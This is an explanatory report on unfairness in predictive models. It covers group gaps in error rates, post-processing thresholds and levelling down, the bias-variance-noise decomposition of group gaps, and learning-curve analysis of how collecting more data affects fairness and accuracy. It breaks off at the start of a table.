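# Bias, variance and noise in group unfairness, and whether more data can reduce it without costing accuracy

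## Group gaps in error and the two ways of reducing them

Banks, hospitals, courts and tax offices use predictive models to estimate things they cannot yet observe: whether a borrower will default, whether a patient will survive intensive care, what a house would sell for. Such models often make more mistakes for one group of people than for another. Researchers in algorithmic fairness measure these differences and try to reduce them, either by adjusting the model until its errors fall more evenly or by giving it better data to learn from. Adjustment tends to make the model less accurate. Better data can narrow the difference and improve accuracy together, though it does not always do so.

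### Measuring error in two groups

A model of this kind learns from labelled examples, each of which records variables about one person, such as age, income or past diagnoses, and the person's actual outcome, called the label. A learning method searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the variables with small errors on these training examples. The developer then checks the rule on examples not used in training, because a flexible rule can memorise its training data and look much better than it is. When the outcome is yes or no, most models first compute a score, usually an estimated probability, and then compare it with a threshold to make a prediction.

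Suppose a hospital trains a model to flag patients with a certain disease and tests it on 1,200 people from two groups. The counts are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, and flagged | 160 | 30 |
| Ill, but not flagged (a miss) | 40 | 20 |
| Healthy, but flagged (a false alarm) | 80 | 15 |
| Healthy, and not flagged | 720 | 135 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 |

The error rate is the share of people the model gets wrong, which is 12% in group A (120 of 1,000) and 17.5% in group B (35 of 200). It is also the average zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The false negative rate is the share of ill people the model misses, which is 20% in group A (40 of 200) and 40% in group B (20 of 50). The false positive rate is the share of healthy people the model wrongly classifies as ill, which is 10% in both groups (80 of 800 and 15 of 150).

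A group gap is the difference between two groups in a model's error on a stated metric. Here it is 5.5 percentage points on the error rate, 20 points on the false negative rate and zero on the false positive rate. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) write it as Γ = |γ₀ − γ₁|, where γ₀ and γ₁ are the two groups' values of the chosen error metric. They call Γ the level of discrimination, but acknowledge that in some domains such a difference may not be discriminatory. This report uses "unfairness" to mean only a group gap in error.

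Which group has the higher error rate can depend on the type of error measured. Chen and colleagues trained a model on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of the women above that line and 38.8% of the men, so its false negative rate was higher for women, though the margin of error on the women's figure, 6.4 points, is wider than the gap. Its false positive rate was higher for men, at 11.1% compared with 3.3% for women, and so was its overall error rate, by about 8.5 points.

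When the outcome is a number, the usual metric is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and truth. A model that predicts 4 stars for a book rated 3, and 4.5 stars for a book rated 5, has squared errors of 1 and 0.25, so its mean squared error is 0.625. In a test on book reviews, Chen and colleagues found a mean squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women.

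Other fairness criteria compare selection rates or calibration instead of errors. Equal selection rates, also called statistical or demographic parity, require the model to flag the same share of each group. The invented model nearly meets this criterion, flagging 24% of group A and 22.5% of group B, even though it misses ill people in group B twice as often. Calibration requires that, in every group, a share p of the people given a predicted risk of p have the outcome. On COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use for defendants, black and white defendants with the same score reoffend at roughly equal rates. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, report that 60% of white and 61% of black defendants with a score of seven out of ten went on to reoffend. Yet among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more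 than twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled high-risk. The two findings are compatible because calibration and equal error rates conflict for any imperfect model when the outcome is more common in one group.

### Adjusting the model

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, sorts the adjustment methods by whether they act on the training data, the training objective, or the outputs of a finished model. Methods that act on the training data reweight or resample existing records to weaken the link between group and outcome. They add no new information about anyone, so they count as adjustment rather than data collection.

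Methods that change the training objective either minimize error among rules whose group gap stays under a limit or add a penalty that grows with the gap. The loss of accuracy can be small. In one test on COMPAS data, in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026), a constrained method cut the gap in error rates from 0.242 to 0.154 while accuracy fell from 0.681 to 0.674.

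The best-known method for finished models comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It sets a separate threshold for each group without changing the model. One fixed threshold per group is enough to equalise false negative rates alone. Equalising false positive rates as well, a criterion they named equalized odds, is harder. Lowering a threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and single thresholds rarely give both groups the same pair of error rates. They therefore use two thresholds within a group. The model predicts no below the lower threshold and yes above the upper one, and between them it predicts yes with a fixed probability.

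The method can use only those combinations of the two error rates that every group's scores can reach, so the worst-served group sets the limit for everyone. Hardt and colleagues counted this as an advantage because it moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better variables and better data.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed why it is hard to equalize error rates between groups without some other loss. If a judge's estimates of defendants' risk are correct, the rule that prevents the most violent crime for a given number of pretrial detentions applies one risk threshold to everybody. Equal false positive rates, or equal detention rates, generally need different thresholds for different races. With the number of detainees fixed, detaining a lower-risk person under such a rule means releasing a higher-risk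 one. Using records on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and detaining 30% of them, they estimated that equal false positive rates would raise violent crime by released defendants by 7%, and equal detention rates would raise it by 9%.

Narla tested group-specific thresholds in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to student grades, with equal selection rates as one target. The thresholds narrowed the gap in those rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been large, and widened it in 3 of the 4 where it had been near zero. The five failures among the large gaps seem to be mostly measurement problems: four disappear when groups with fewer than 30 test records are excluded, and the fifth reverses when the thresholds come from held-out data. Accuracy fell by between about zero and 15.9 points. These figures overstate the accuracy lost to fairness, because the adjusted models were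 also optimized for balanced accuracy, which weights the two outcomes equally, while the models Narla compared them with were not.

### Levelling down

The gap in error between two groups shrinks if error falls for the worse-served group or rises for the better-served group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second way levelling down when no one else benefits.

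The invented hospital shows why a method might do this. Its developer wants equal false negative rates and can only move thresholds. Lowering group B's threshold until the model catches 10 more ill people brings that group's rate down to 20%. If this also flags 30 more healthy people, total errors rise from 155 to 175. The developer could instead raise group A's threshold until the model misses 40 more ill people, which brings that group's rate up to 40%. If this also removes 30 false alarms, total errors rise only to 165. Both moves close the gap, so a method that looks for the highest accuracy at equal rates will choose the second, which leaves 40 more patients in group A untreated and does nothing for group B.

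In practice, the solution that loses the least accuracy usually combines both ways of reducing the gap, because it changes the predictions the model was least sure of, and both groups have some of those. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, the disadvantaged group gained and the advantaged group lost. The usual summary, a single figure for the gap, does not show that loss. They propose setting a minimum rate for each group, such as the share of cancers the model must catch, instead of requiring equality.

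Equalizing error rates sometimes lowers accuracy for every group. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, applied equalized-odds thresholds to four prediction tasks built on US census data. Accuracy fell by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex. Balanced accuracy fell less, by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off group. An auditor might well have rejected most of these models anyway, because only 1.7% of the cases where the thresholds narrowed a race or sex gap stayed within one point of the unadjusted model's accuracy.

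The pattern also appears outside benchmarks. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that a change Meta made to its advertising system under a legal settlement improved the compliance metrics but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities such as housing. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) stress-tested adjustment methods for systems that identify struggling students, and found that the methods can satisfy the official fairness metrics while leaving the burden of errors in place or making it worse.

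### Changing the data

The alternative is to keep the objective and the thresholds fixed and change the training data. This can be done in four distinct ways, and each needs its own evidence.

A developer can collect more examples from the same population. The hospital keeps recording patients as before, and both groups grow in proportion, from 1,000 and 200 to perhaps 5,000 and 1,000. The new records resemble the old ones, so adding them doesn't create a mismatch between the training data and the people the model will be used on. The obstacle is money, because labels can be expensive, for instance when an expert has to read each scan.

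A developer can collect more examples from one group, typically the one with fewer records or higher error. This changes the allocation, the share of the training set that comes from each group. Chen and colleagues suggested that extra reviews of books by the less represented gender might remove the book-rating gap entirely. However, because a single model serves both groups, fitting it more closely to one may make it fit the other less well.

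Examples can also come from other sources, such as another hospital, another state, or a public dataset assembled for a different purpose. This is often the cheapest way to get a lot of data quickly, but it risks distribution shift, where the population that supplied the training data differs from the one on which the model will be used.

Finally, a developer can record more variables about each person, which adds columns to the data, whereas the other three methods add rows. For example, American counties tax homes on an estimated market value, and most assessors estimate it from sparse information such as size and age. Buyers and sellers know far more, from tours and inspections. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* that the assessors' estimates therefore fall too close to the local average, so owners of cheap homes pay too much tax and owners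 of expensive homes too little. An assessor with more sales records but the same few variables still could not know which of two similar-looking houses has a rotten roof.

### The dispute over the trade-off

In 2018, Chen, Johansson and Sontag first made the case for better data as a general remedy, in response to a run of papers that added penalties, constraints and corrections to models. Citing Corbett-Davies and colleagues, they noted that such restrictions can lower accuracy, and argued that any loss of accuracy may be too much in medicine or criminal justice. They called randomised predictions ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how sick a patient is. They proposed splitting the group gap into bias, variance and noise to diagnose it before constraining the model. On their view, trading accuracy for fairness makes sense only if the model is already close to the best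 possible and nobody can measure further variables. Otherwise, they argued, fairness calls for "investment in data collection and model development".

Work from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study a single linear model that must serve two groups. The frontier is the set of models that cannot be made fairer without losing accuracy, or more accurate without losing fairness. Locating it exactly would take infinite data, and a model trained on a finite sample falls short of it. They also show that estimation error can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even when the overall loss is slight. So fairness and accuracy can trade off at the frontier while a model that falls short of it can still improve on both.

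Some of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is mathematically unavoidable, at least when fairness means equal selection rates. *FairSplit* (2026) restates a result of Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon that if a model's selection rates differ by less than the groups' base rates do, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between those two gaps. In the invented hospital, the disease affects 20% of group A and 25% of group B, so a model that flagged equal shares of both would have error rates adding up to at least 5 percentage points. The bound does not apply to closing gaps in error, since a perfect model has no such gap.

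How far real models are from the frontier has to be measured, and property tax models seem to be far from it. Smith and colleagues used 26 million home sales from 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties to simulate assessment models with more and fewer variables, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99% of the time. Fairness in this study means that owners of cheap and expensive homes pay tax in the same proportion to value, not that two demographic groups have equal error rates. Smith and colleagues do not expect every domain to behave this way, and they accept that if no one can improve accuracy for the worst-off group, the only way to equalise errors is to make accuracy worse for the others.

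Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, forced models of reoffending to give Black and non-Black people similar rates of high-risk predictions. Measured accuracy fell by 30.93% for Black people and by 4.51% for everyone else. They argue that this is a poor measure of accuracy because the label is rearrest, and policing distorts who gets rearrested. As they acknowledge, reliable data on who commits crimes does not exist, so nobody can check how much of the measured loss is real. Collecting more rearrest records would not settle this, because the new records would carry the same distortion.

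## Splitting a group gap into bias, variance and noise

New records can correct some of a model's errors but not others. A model may misjudge a patient because the recorded variables do not settle whether the patient is ill (noise), because the learning method cannot represent the pattern in those variables (bias), or because the training records were a misleading sample (variance). Chen and colleagues measure these contributions and write the gap between two groups as the sum of the groups' differences in each. The definitions come from Pedro Domingos's *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications* (2000), which was not about fairness. Domingos wanted one definition of bias and variance for every loss function, when researchers had proposed half a dozen incompatible ones for yes-or-no predictions.

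### Bias, variance and noise at one point

Suppose a hospital could draw many training sets of the same size from the same population and train a model on each. The models would disagree about some patients, so each point, meaning one combination of recorded variables and group, has a spread of predictions. Each point also has a spread of outcomes, since two patients with identical records may differ in whether they have the disease.

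The optimal prediction at a point is the one with the lowest average loss over the outcomes there, which is the mean outcome under squared loss and the more common outcome under zero-one loss. The main prediction is the value with the lowest average loss against the trained models' predictions, which is their mean under squared loss and their majority vote under zero-one loss. In Domingos's examples, if 60% of the models predict class 1, the main prediction under zero-one loss is class 1. If four models predict 1, 1, 2 and 2, the main prediction under squared loss is 1.5.

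Three quantities follow at each point:

- Noise, N, is the average loss of the optimal prediction against the actual outcomes.
- Bias, B, is the loss of the main prediction against the optimal prediction.
- Variance, V, is the average loss of the individual models' predictions against the main prediction.

Noise does not involve the trained models, and variance does not involve the outcomes. Under squared loss, B is already a squared distance, and some authors call it "bias squared".

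If a book is equally likely, given the model's inputs, to get 3 or 5 stars from its next reviewer, the optimal prediction is 4 and the noise is 1. If half of the trained models predict 3 and half predict 4, the main prediction is 3.5, and the bias and variance are each 0.25. The noise, bias and variance add up to 1.5. The four equally likely pairs of outcome and prediction have squared errors of 0, 1, 4 and 1, which also average 1.5.

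Under squared loss the sum always comes out right. To see why, write the error as

outcome − prediction = (outcome − optimal) + (optimal − main) + (main − prediction).

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squares of the three brackets, which average to N, B and V, plus three cross-products. The outer two brackets each average to zero, because the mean outcome is the optimal prediction and the mean of the models' predictions is the main prediction. The middle bracket is constant, so the two cross-products containing it also average to zero. The cross-product of the outer brackets averages to zero too, because the patient was not used in training, so the outcome varies independently of the prediction.

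### From one point to a gap between groups

Averaging each term over the people in a group gives that group's noise, bias and variance. Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues states that a group's expected error is their sum,

γ = N + B + V,

and that the expected gap between groups 0 and 1 is

Γ = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

The theorem covers the mean squared error, the error rate, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. For the yes-or-no metrics, it multiplies N and V by weights, discussed below.

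The three differences can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. The example below compares two invented groups, first with the data a developer has now and then with many more records of the same kind.

| | Noise | Bias | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, now | 10% | 6% | 2% | 18% |
| Group B, now | 4% | 4% | 10% | 18% |
| Group A, more data | 10% | 6% | 1% | 17% |
| Group B, more data | 4% | 4% | 2% | 10% |

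The groups start with no gap because group B's higher variance offsets group A's higher noise and bias. The new records mainly reduce variance, so accuracy improves for both groups but far more for group B, and a gap of 7 points opens. An auditor who checked only the gap would approve the original model and object to the new one, even though the new one is more accurate for both groups.

Averaging over training sets can also hide gaps in individual models, because Chen and colleagues average the signed difference between the groups before taking its absolute value. Suppose half of all training sets produced a model that errs 5 points more often in group A, and the other half produced one that errs 5 points more often in group B. The expected gap would be zero, but any model the hospital deployed would have a gap of 5 points.

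### Weights for yes-or-no predictions

For zero-one loss the plain sum of N, B and V does not equal the error. Earlier researchers had responded by changing the definitions, with odd results such as negative variance, or bias in a classifier that is already optimal. Domingos kept the definitions and added weights:

error = cₙN + B + cᵥV.

The weight cₙ is 2P − 1, where P is the share of trained models that make the optimal prediction at that point. The weight cᵥ is +1 where the main prediction is optimal and −1 where it is not.

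If patients' records imply an 80% chance of disease, the optimal prediction is 1 (ill). This is wrong for one patient in five, so the noise is 0.2. How bias, variance and noise add up depends on how many of the trained models predict 0.

| | 25% of models predict 0 | 60% of models predict 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Main prediction | 1 | 0 |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Weighted noise, cₙN | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04 |
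| Weighted variance, cᵥV | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Error | 0.35 | 0.56 |

Counting the errors directly gives the same results. When 25% of the models predict 0, the 75% that predict 1 are wrong for a fifth of the patients and the rest are wrong for four fifths, so the error is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. When 60% predict 0, the error is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56.

The variance has a minus sign because, when there are only two possible answers and the majority of models has the wrong one, every model that disagrees with the majority makes the optimal prediction. Disagreement among the models therefore lowers the error. If 90% of the models predicted 0 instead of 60%, the variance would fall from 0.40 to 0.10 and the error would rise from 0.56 to 0.74. Domingos used this to explain why unstable methods such as decision trees often do well on small training sets. If extra records collected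 to reduce variance only make the models agree more on a wrong answer, the people at that point are worse off. Whether a whole group gains depends on how many of its members are at points where the majority of models is right.

Noise can also lower the error. A model that predicts 0 at this point is right about the 20% of patients who are healthy, and it would be right more often if more patients were healthy.

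Write q for the share of models that do not make the optimal prediction. The weighted sum then reduces to

error = N + q(1 − 2N).

Because q and N multiply each other, the harm from unstable models depends on how noisy the outcome is. At N = 0.5 the outcome is a coin toss, so every prediction is wrong half the time and disagreement among models adds no error. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, calls a split "clean" if the variance does not depend on the outcomes, the noise does not depend on the predictions, and the three parts add up. Heskes proved that zero-one loss, unlike squared loss, has no clean split under any definition of the main prediction, so Chen and colleagues could not have avoided the weights by defining their terms differently.

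The split is also unstable where the trained models are almost evenly divided, because the main prediction can flip back and forth, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out. In the example, when the share of models predicting 0 rises from 49% to 51%, the error rises only from 0.494 to 0.506, but the bias jumps from 0 to 1 and the weighted variance drops from +0.49 to −0.49. Estimates from a limited number of retrained models could give either result. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* instead defines variance without a main prediction, which means giving up the decomposition.

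### False negatives and false positives

Chen and colleagues extended the theorem to false negative and false positive rates by working through each combination of outcome, optimal prediction and model prediction. Each rate covers only people with the relevant outcome. An ill patient has a noise of 0 if the optimal prediction is "ill" and 1 if it is "healthy". At the point in the worked example, every ill patient has a noise of 0, so when a quarter of the models predict "healthy", the false negative rate equals the variance, 0.25. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) uses the same split, including for false negative rates, to study image classifiers trained to be fair.

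Noise means something different for these metrics, because the optimal prediction is still the one that minimises false positives and false negatives together. If patients have a 30% chance of disease, the optimal prediction is "healthy", so every ill patient among them counts as noise. A hospital that set its threshold at 25% would flag them all, missing no ill patients but giving the other 70% a false alarm. In the theorem, its models would have a bias of 1 and a weighted noise of −1, which add up to a false negative rate of zero. Noise therefore sets a minimum for the error rate and the mean squared error but not for the false negative rate, and two groups can differ in this kind of noise even when a change of threshold would remove the gap in their false negative rates.

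### Whether noise cancels when two models are compared

A developer who cannot measure the noise might still hope to compare two models. Chen and colleagues remark that in such a comparison the noise terms cancel, because noise does not depend on the model. Under squared loss this is correct. Subtracting one model's signed gap from the other's removes N₀ − N₁ and leaves only differences in bias and variance. The developer can estimate the variance by retraining, and what remains is the difference in bias. (The signs matter. If one model does worse on group A and the other on group B, subtracting the absolute gaps leaves noise in the result.)

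The remark fails for the error rate. At the worked point the noise is 0.2 whichever models the hospital trains, but the noise term in the sum is 0.10 in one column of the table and −0.04 in the other. In their appendix, Chen and colleagues note that under zero-one loss the two groups' noise terms do not cancel even when noise is the same for everyone, because the terms depend on cₙ. Since cₙ depends on how often the trained models make the optimal prediction, the terms do not cancel between two models either. The test Chen and colleagues propose for comparing models assumes that noise drops out, so it is sound for mean squared error but not in general for error rates.

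*Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) applies the split to training on a mix of labelled and unlabelled records. It repeats the claim that noise has nothing to do with the model, which is true of N at a point but not of the weighted noise term in a group's error rate.

The comparison can be rescued by a different split, which Gareth James published in 2003 and which Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, restate. James measured each step by its effect on the error:

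- the noise is the error of the optimal prediction;
- the bias effect is the extra error from using the main prediction instead;
- the variance effect is the further change from using individual models instead of the main prediction.

At the worked point with 60% of models predicting 0, the noise, bias effect and variance effect are 0.2, 0.6 and −0.24, which add up to 0.56. With 25% predicting 0, they are 0.2, 0 and 0.15, which add up to 0.35. The noise is 0.2 both times, so it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. The difference between two models' bias effects is the difference between the error rates of their majority votes, which a developer can measure on test data. This version is safer for error rates, although its variance effect depends on the outcomes as well as the models.

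### Unequal noise and equal noise

Proposition 1 of Chen and colleagues concerns two groups with different noise. No model can then have an expected gap of zero, they show, unless it has additional information or has more bias or variance than the optimal model. The proof takes one line. If the gap is zero, then

N₁ − N₀ = (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁).

The left side is not zero, but the optimal model has no bias and no variance, which makes the right side zero, so the model cannot satisfy the equation. For error rates, N in the proposition should mean the unweighted noise. This is the noise term of the optimal model, for which cₙ is 1 everywhere.

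For the error rate and the mean squared error, neither group's error can fall below its noise. In the invented table, the noise is 10% for group A and 4% for group B, so the two groups can have equal errors only at 10% or above. Making the errors exactly equal therefore leaves group B with at least 6 points of error that a better model using the same variables would avoid.

A model that starts far from these floors can still improve for both groups, for instance from errors of 25% and 12% to 10% each. Chen and colleagues nonetheless use Proposition 1 to describe most fairness adjustments as offsetting a difference in noise with a difference in bias or variance.

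Proposition 2 covers noise that is the same at every point for everyone. Under squared loss, it adds nothing to the gap because both groups have the same average noise. Any gap must then come from bias or variance, and Chen and colleagues conclude that adding randomness to the predictions would be a poor remedy.

The same does not hold for error rates. Suppose the noise is 0.2 everywhere, and that every trained model makes the optimal prediction in group A, while a quarter of them do not in group B. The error rates are then 0.20 and 0.35. The whole gap of 15 points comes from unstable models, and it would vanish if they all made the optimal prediction. But the formula assigns group A a noise term of 0.20 and group B one of 0.10, so taken literally, noise lowers group B's error by 10 points relative to group A's and variance raises it by 25.

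*Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) shows that a gap can remain with unlimited data, even when the labels are correct and both groups have the same true function and equal noise. This is consistent with Proposition 2, because the noise is in the recorded variables and Proposition 2 is about the outcome given those variables. For example, if a test measures every applicant's ability with the same random error, the best guess from a single score lies between the score and the average ability of all applicants. If one group is small and its average is far from the overall average, that adjustment moves its members' predictions too far toward the overall average.

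Chen and colleagues count this error as bias because their optimal prediction takes group membership into account. A model that is not given group membership cannot match that prediction, however flexible it is and however many records it is trained on. This limitation applies to their own experiments, where they left the protected attribute out of the models.

### Which remedy each term points to

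Chen and colleagues propose collecting more examples to reduce variance, using a different class of model to reduce bias, and adding more variables to reduce noise. They illustrate these remedies with three pictures, all of which assume that neither the outcome nor the prediction depends on the group once the variables are known.

Chen and colleagues illustrate variance with two groups that have the same distribution of variables, so that bias and noise are equal, and attribute any gap to variance alone. But if the groups also have the same link between variables and outcome, and the model does not use group membership, every trained model has exactly the same error in both populations. A gap could then appear only by chance, in a limited sample of test cases.

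Variance can differ lastingly between groups only if the groups themselves differ in some way. Chen and colleagues suggest two possible causes, unequal numbers of records and unequal spread in the variables, either of them combined with a model flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. For example, a hospital might have 1,000 records from one group and 200 from the other. More records from the smaller group would reduce the variance of the model's predictions for that group, where they are least reliable. Learning curves can show how fast the variance falls as records are added.

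Domingos notes in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, the longer version of the paper, that training many models and averaging them often reduces variance too. The hospital can do that with the records it already has, so averaging is worth trying before an expensive round of labelling.

Chen and colleagues illustrate bias with a model that suits one group better than the other. Suppose the true outcome is the square of some variable x, but the developer fits a straight line. If most people have x spread evenly between 0 and 1, the line that fits them best is x − 1/6, which is off by at most 0.17 for them. Someone with x = 3 has an outcome of 9 and a prediction of about 2.8. If one group has mostly small values of x and the other has many large ones, the gap between their errors is wide. A million more records from the same population would still produce a straight line. A model that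 can represent a curve would fix the problem for both groups.

Penalties and after-the-fact corrections, Chen and colleagues add, in effect increase the bias of one group.

Groups can also differ in how the variables relate to the outcome. For this case, *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (2021) describes an alternative split by Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon, which bounds the gap in classification error by the groups' noise, the distance between their distributions of variables, and the disagreement between their optimal decision rules. Under Chen and colleagues' definitions, that disagreement would show up as bias in a model that uses one rule for both groups. Making the groups' variables look more alike does not reliably reduce the gap, because it can increase the noise.

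Noise dominates in the remaining picture. One group has more of its members at points that are hard to predict, so even the optimal model has a gap. Chen and colleagues describe noise as the effect of unrecorded variables, and recording some of them can reduce it. Suppose a lab test divides the patients at the point in the worked example into three quarters with a 98% chance of disease and one quarter with a 26% chance. The overall chance is still 80%, but the optimal prediction is now "healthy" for the patients with a 26% chance, and the noise falls from 0.20 to 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.26 = 0.08. Adding more patients with the same recorded variables would have left the noise at 0.20.

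A new variable can never raise the noise, since the optimal prediction need not use it. It can raise the variance, because the learning method has more to fit from the same number of records. If the lab test is informative for only one group, it reduces only that group's noise, which narrows the gap if that group was worse off and widens it if the other group was.

The matching is a rule of thumb. Brown and Ali show that, for squared loss and a family of related losses, bias has two parts. One is the shortfall of the best model in the chosen class, which is what people usually mean when they blame the model. The other comes from training on a finite sample. It can be negative because the average of many simple models may be more flexible than any one of them. For example, averaging decision trees that each make a single cut can produce a staircase-shaped function that no single one of those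 trees could represent.

In a synthetic test with regression trees, Brown and Ali found that bias fell to zero once the trees were more than six levels deep, even though the best possible tree of that depth still had avoidable error. Measuring no bias therefore does not show that the model class is rich enough. Variance includes the error from a training procedure that stops short of the best fit, and more records may not remove that error.

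More data can also reduce bias. Many methods add a fixed penalty that pulls a model towards simple answers, and this penalty has less effect as the number of records grows. A difference in bias between groups may therefore shrink with more data, even though the listed remedy is a new model class.

Tools differ in what they mean by bias and variance. *FairTree* (2026), a method for finding subgroups that a model serves badly, attributes a difference between two subgroups to bias if their difference in bias is at least 1.5 times their difference in variance, to variance if the reverse is true, and to both otherwise. It treats a difference in bias as a typical sign of poor calibration, which is not how Chen and colleagues define bias. Before buying data because of a "variance" finding, a developer should check whether the tool measured how predictions change from one training set to another.

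### What the split leaves out

All the terms are defined against the recorded outcome, which is assumed to be correct. Chen and colleagues exclude historical bias in labels from the scope of their work, and the slides for their conference talk include the line "We rely on accurate Y labels". A model of reoffending that perfectly reproduces the distortions in rearrest records therefore has no bias in this sense.

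The split also doesn't show why a term differs between groups. One group may have more noise because its illness is less predictable, or because its doctors ordered fewer tests. The noise term could be the same in both cases, but only the second would point to a failure of care. Chen and colleagues refer to research on causal inference for determining which sources of a gap are unfair.

Theorem 1 also assumes that a trained model always gives the same answer for the same record. The randomised thresholds of Hardt and colleagues break this assumption. Chen and colleagues suggest treating this randomness like that of the training sets, which makes it additional variance for one of the groups. At the worked point, if every trained model made the optimal prediction, randomly reversing a quarter of the predictions would raise the error from 0.20 to 0.35, the same as if a quarter of the models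 had made the opposite prediction. Unlike the variance that comes from small samples, the variance from randomised thresholds does not shrink when the hospital collects more records.

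## What theory predicts when more examples are collected

To predict the effect of new records, Chen and colleagues use a learning curve, which gives a model's error as a function of the number of training examples. They assume that once a group has enough records, its curve follows an inverse power law,

error = a × n^(−b) + d,

where n is the number of the group's records and a, b and d are constants that can differ between groups. More records shrink a × n^(−b), the reducible error. They do not touch d, the floor, which holds the group's noise and any lasting bias. The exponent b sets the pace. Halving the reducible error takes twice as many records if b = 1 and four times as many if b = 0.5.

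The law is exact in simple cases. Suppose a hospital predicts each patient's length of stay with the average of n past stays, which have a variance of 4. The mean squared error for a new patient is 4/n + 4. The constant 4 is noise, because patients' stays vary, and the 4/n is there because the average of n stays differs slightly from the true average.

For more complicated methods, the power law is an empirical regularity. Chen and colleagues cite evidence for it in methods ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar records, to deep neural networks. A power-law curve always falls, and by less with each extra record. An earlier database suggested that the large majority of real learning curves behave this way. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a successor with finer resolution, reports more curves that break the pattern and calls that conclusion premature.

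### How a gap can close and reopen

If two groups have the same floor, enough records will remove the gap between them. If their floors differ, the gap tends towards the difference between the floors, but not necessarily steadily. Chen and colleagues give the example of one group with an error of 100/x² + 1 and another with an error of 50/x, where x is the amount of data from each group. The units are arbitrary.

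| x | Group A: 100/x² + 1 | Group B: 50/x | Gap | Higher error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 50 | 51 | A |
| 2.1 | 24 | 24 | 0 | neither |
| 4 | 7.25 | 12.5 | 5.25 | B |
| 47.9 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0 | neither |
| 480 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | A |
| unlimited | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |

The gap closes, reopens with the other group worse off, closes again and then settles at 1. Chen and colleagues show that the difference between two power-law curves has at most one turning point, which is at x = 4 in this example, so it changes sign at most twice. If the two curves have the same exponent, it changes sign at most once.

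Both groups' errors fall at every step in the table, even after 47.9, where the gap widens. A gap measured at one sample size is a poor guide to the gap at another, so Chen and colleagues fit curves to each group's errors and extrapolate, although floors are hard to estimate from samples of ordinary size.

### Records from other groups

Chen and colleagues' curve for a group counts only that group's own records, but a single model learns from everyone's. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add a term for the whole training set. With n_g records from group g and n records in total, their model is

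error of group g = s² × n_g^(−p) + t² × n^(−q) + d.

The constant s reflects what the model can learn only from the group's own records, and t reflects what it can learn from any group's records. The values of s, t and the floor d can differ between groups, but the exponents p and q are the same for all. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other groups' records don't help and t is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the prediction, and the model reflects this, s is zero and only the total number of records matters.

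Most cases lie in between. Rolf and colleagues analyze a linear model in which every variable has the same effect in both groups but the groups have different baselines. Suppose there are 20 variables, the noise variance is 1, and one group supplies 100 of 10,000 records. That group's mean squared error is about 1.01. Its own 100 records are needed only to estimate its baseline, which adds 1/100 to the error, while all 10,000 records help estimate the shared effects, which adds about 20/10,000. A model trained on the group's 100 records alone would have an error of about 1.27.

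### The split that minimises overall error

Suppose a developer can afford n records and can choose how many come from each group. The overall error is the average of the groups' errors, weighted by prevalence, which is each group's share of the population the model will serve. Neither t² × n^(−q) nor d depends on the split. The developer therefore only has to minimise the sum, over the groups, of

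prevalence × s² × (share of the records × n)^(−p).

One extra record from a group lowers this sum by an amount proportional to prevalence × s² × share^(−(p+1)). If that gain is larger for one group than for another, moving a record to the group with the larger gain lowers the overall error. At the best split the gains are therefore equal, which means that

share is proportional to (prevalence × s²)^(1/(p+1)).

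If the groups differ only in size, s² drops out and each group's share is proportional to prevalence^(1/(p+1)). Because the exponent is below 1, the shares differ less than the prevalences do, and with two groups the smaller one gets more than its population share. Under proportional sampling, an added example reduces error more in a small group than in a large one, and this outweighs the small group's lower weight in the average.

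In an invented example, group A is 90% of the population and group B is 10%. There are 10,000 records to collect, with p = 1, s² = 100, t = 0 and a floor of 5% for both groups.

| Records from A / B | Error, A | Error, B | Gap (points) | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
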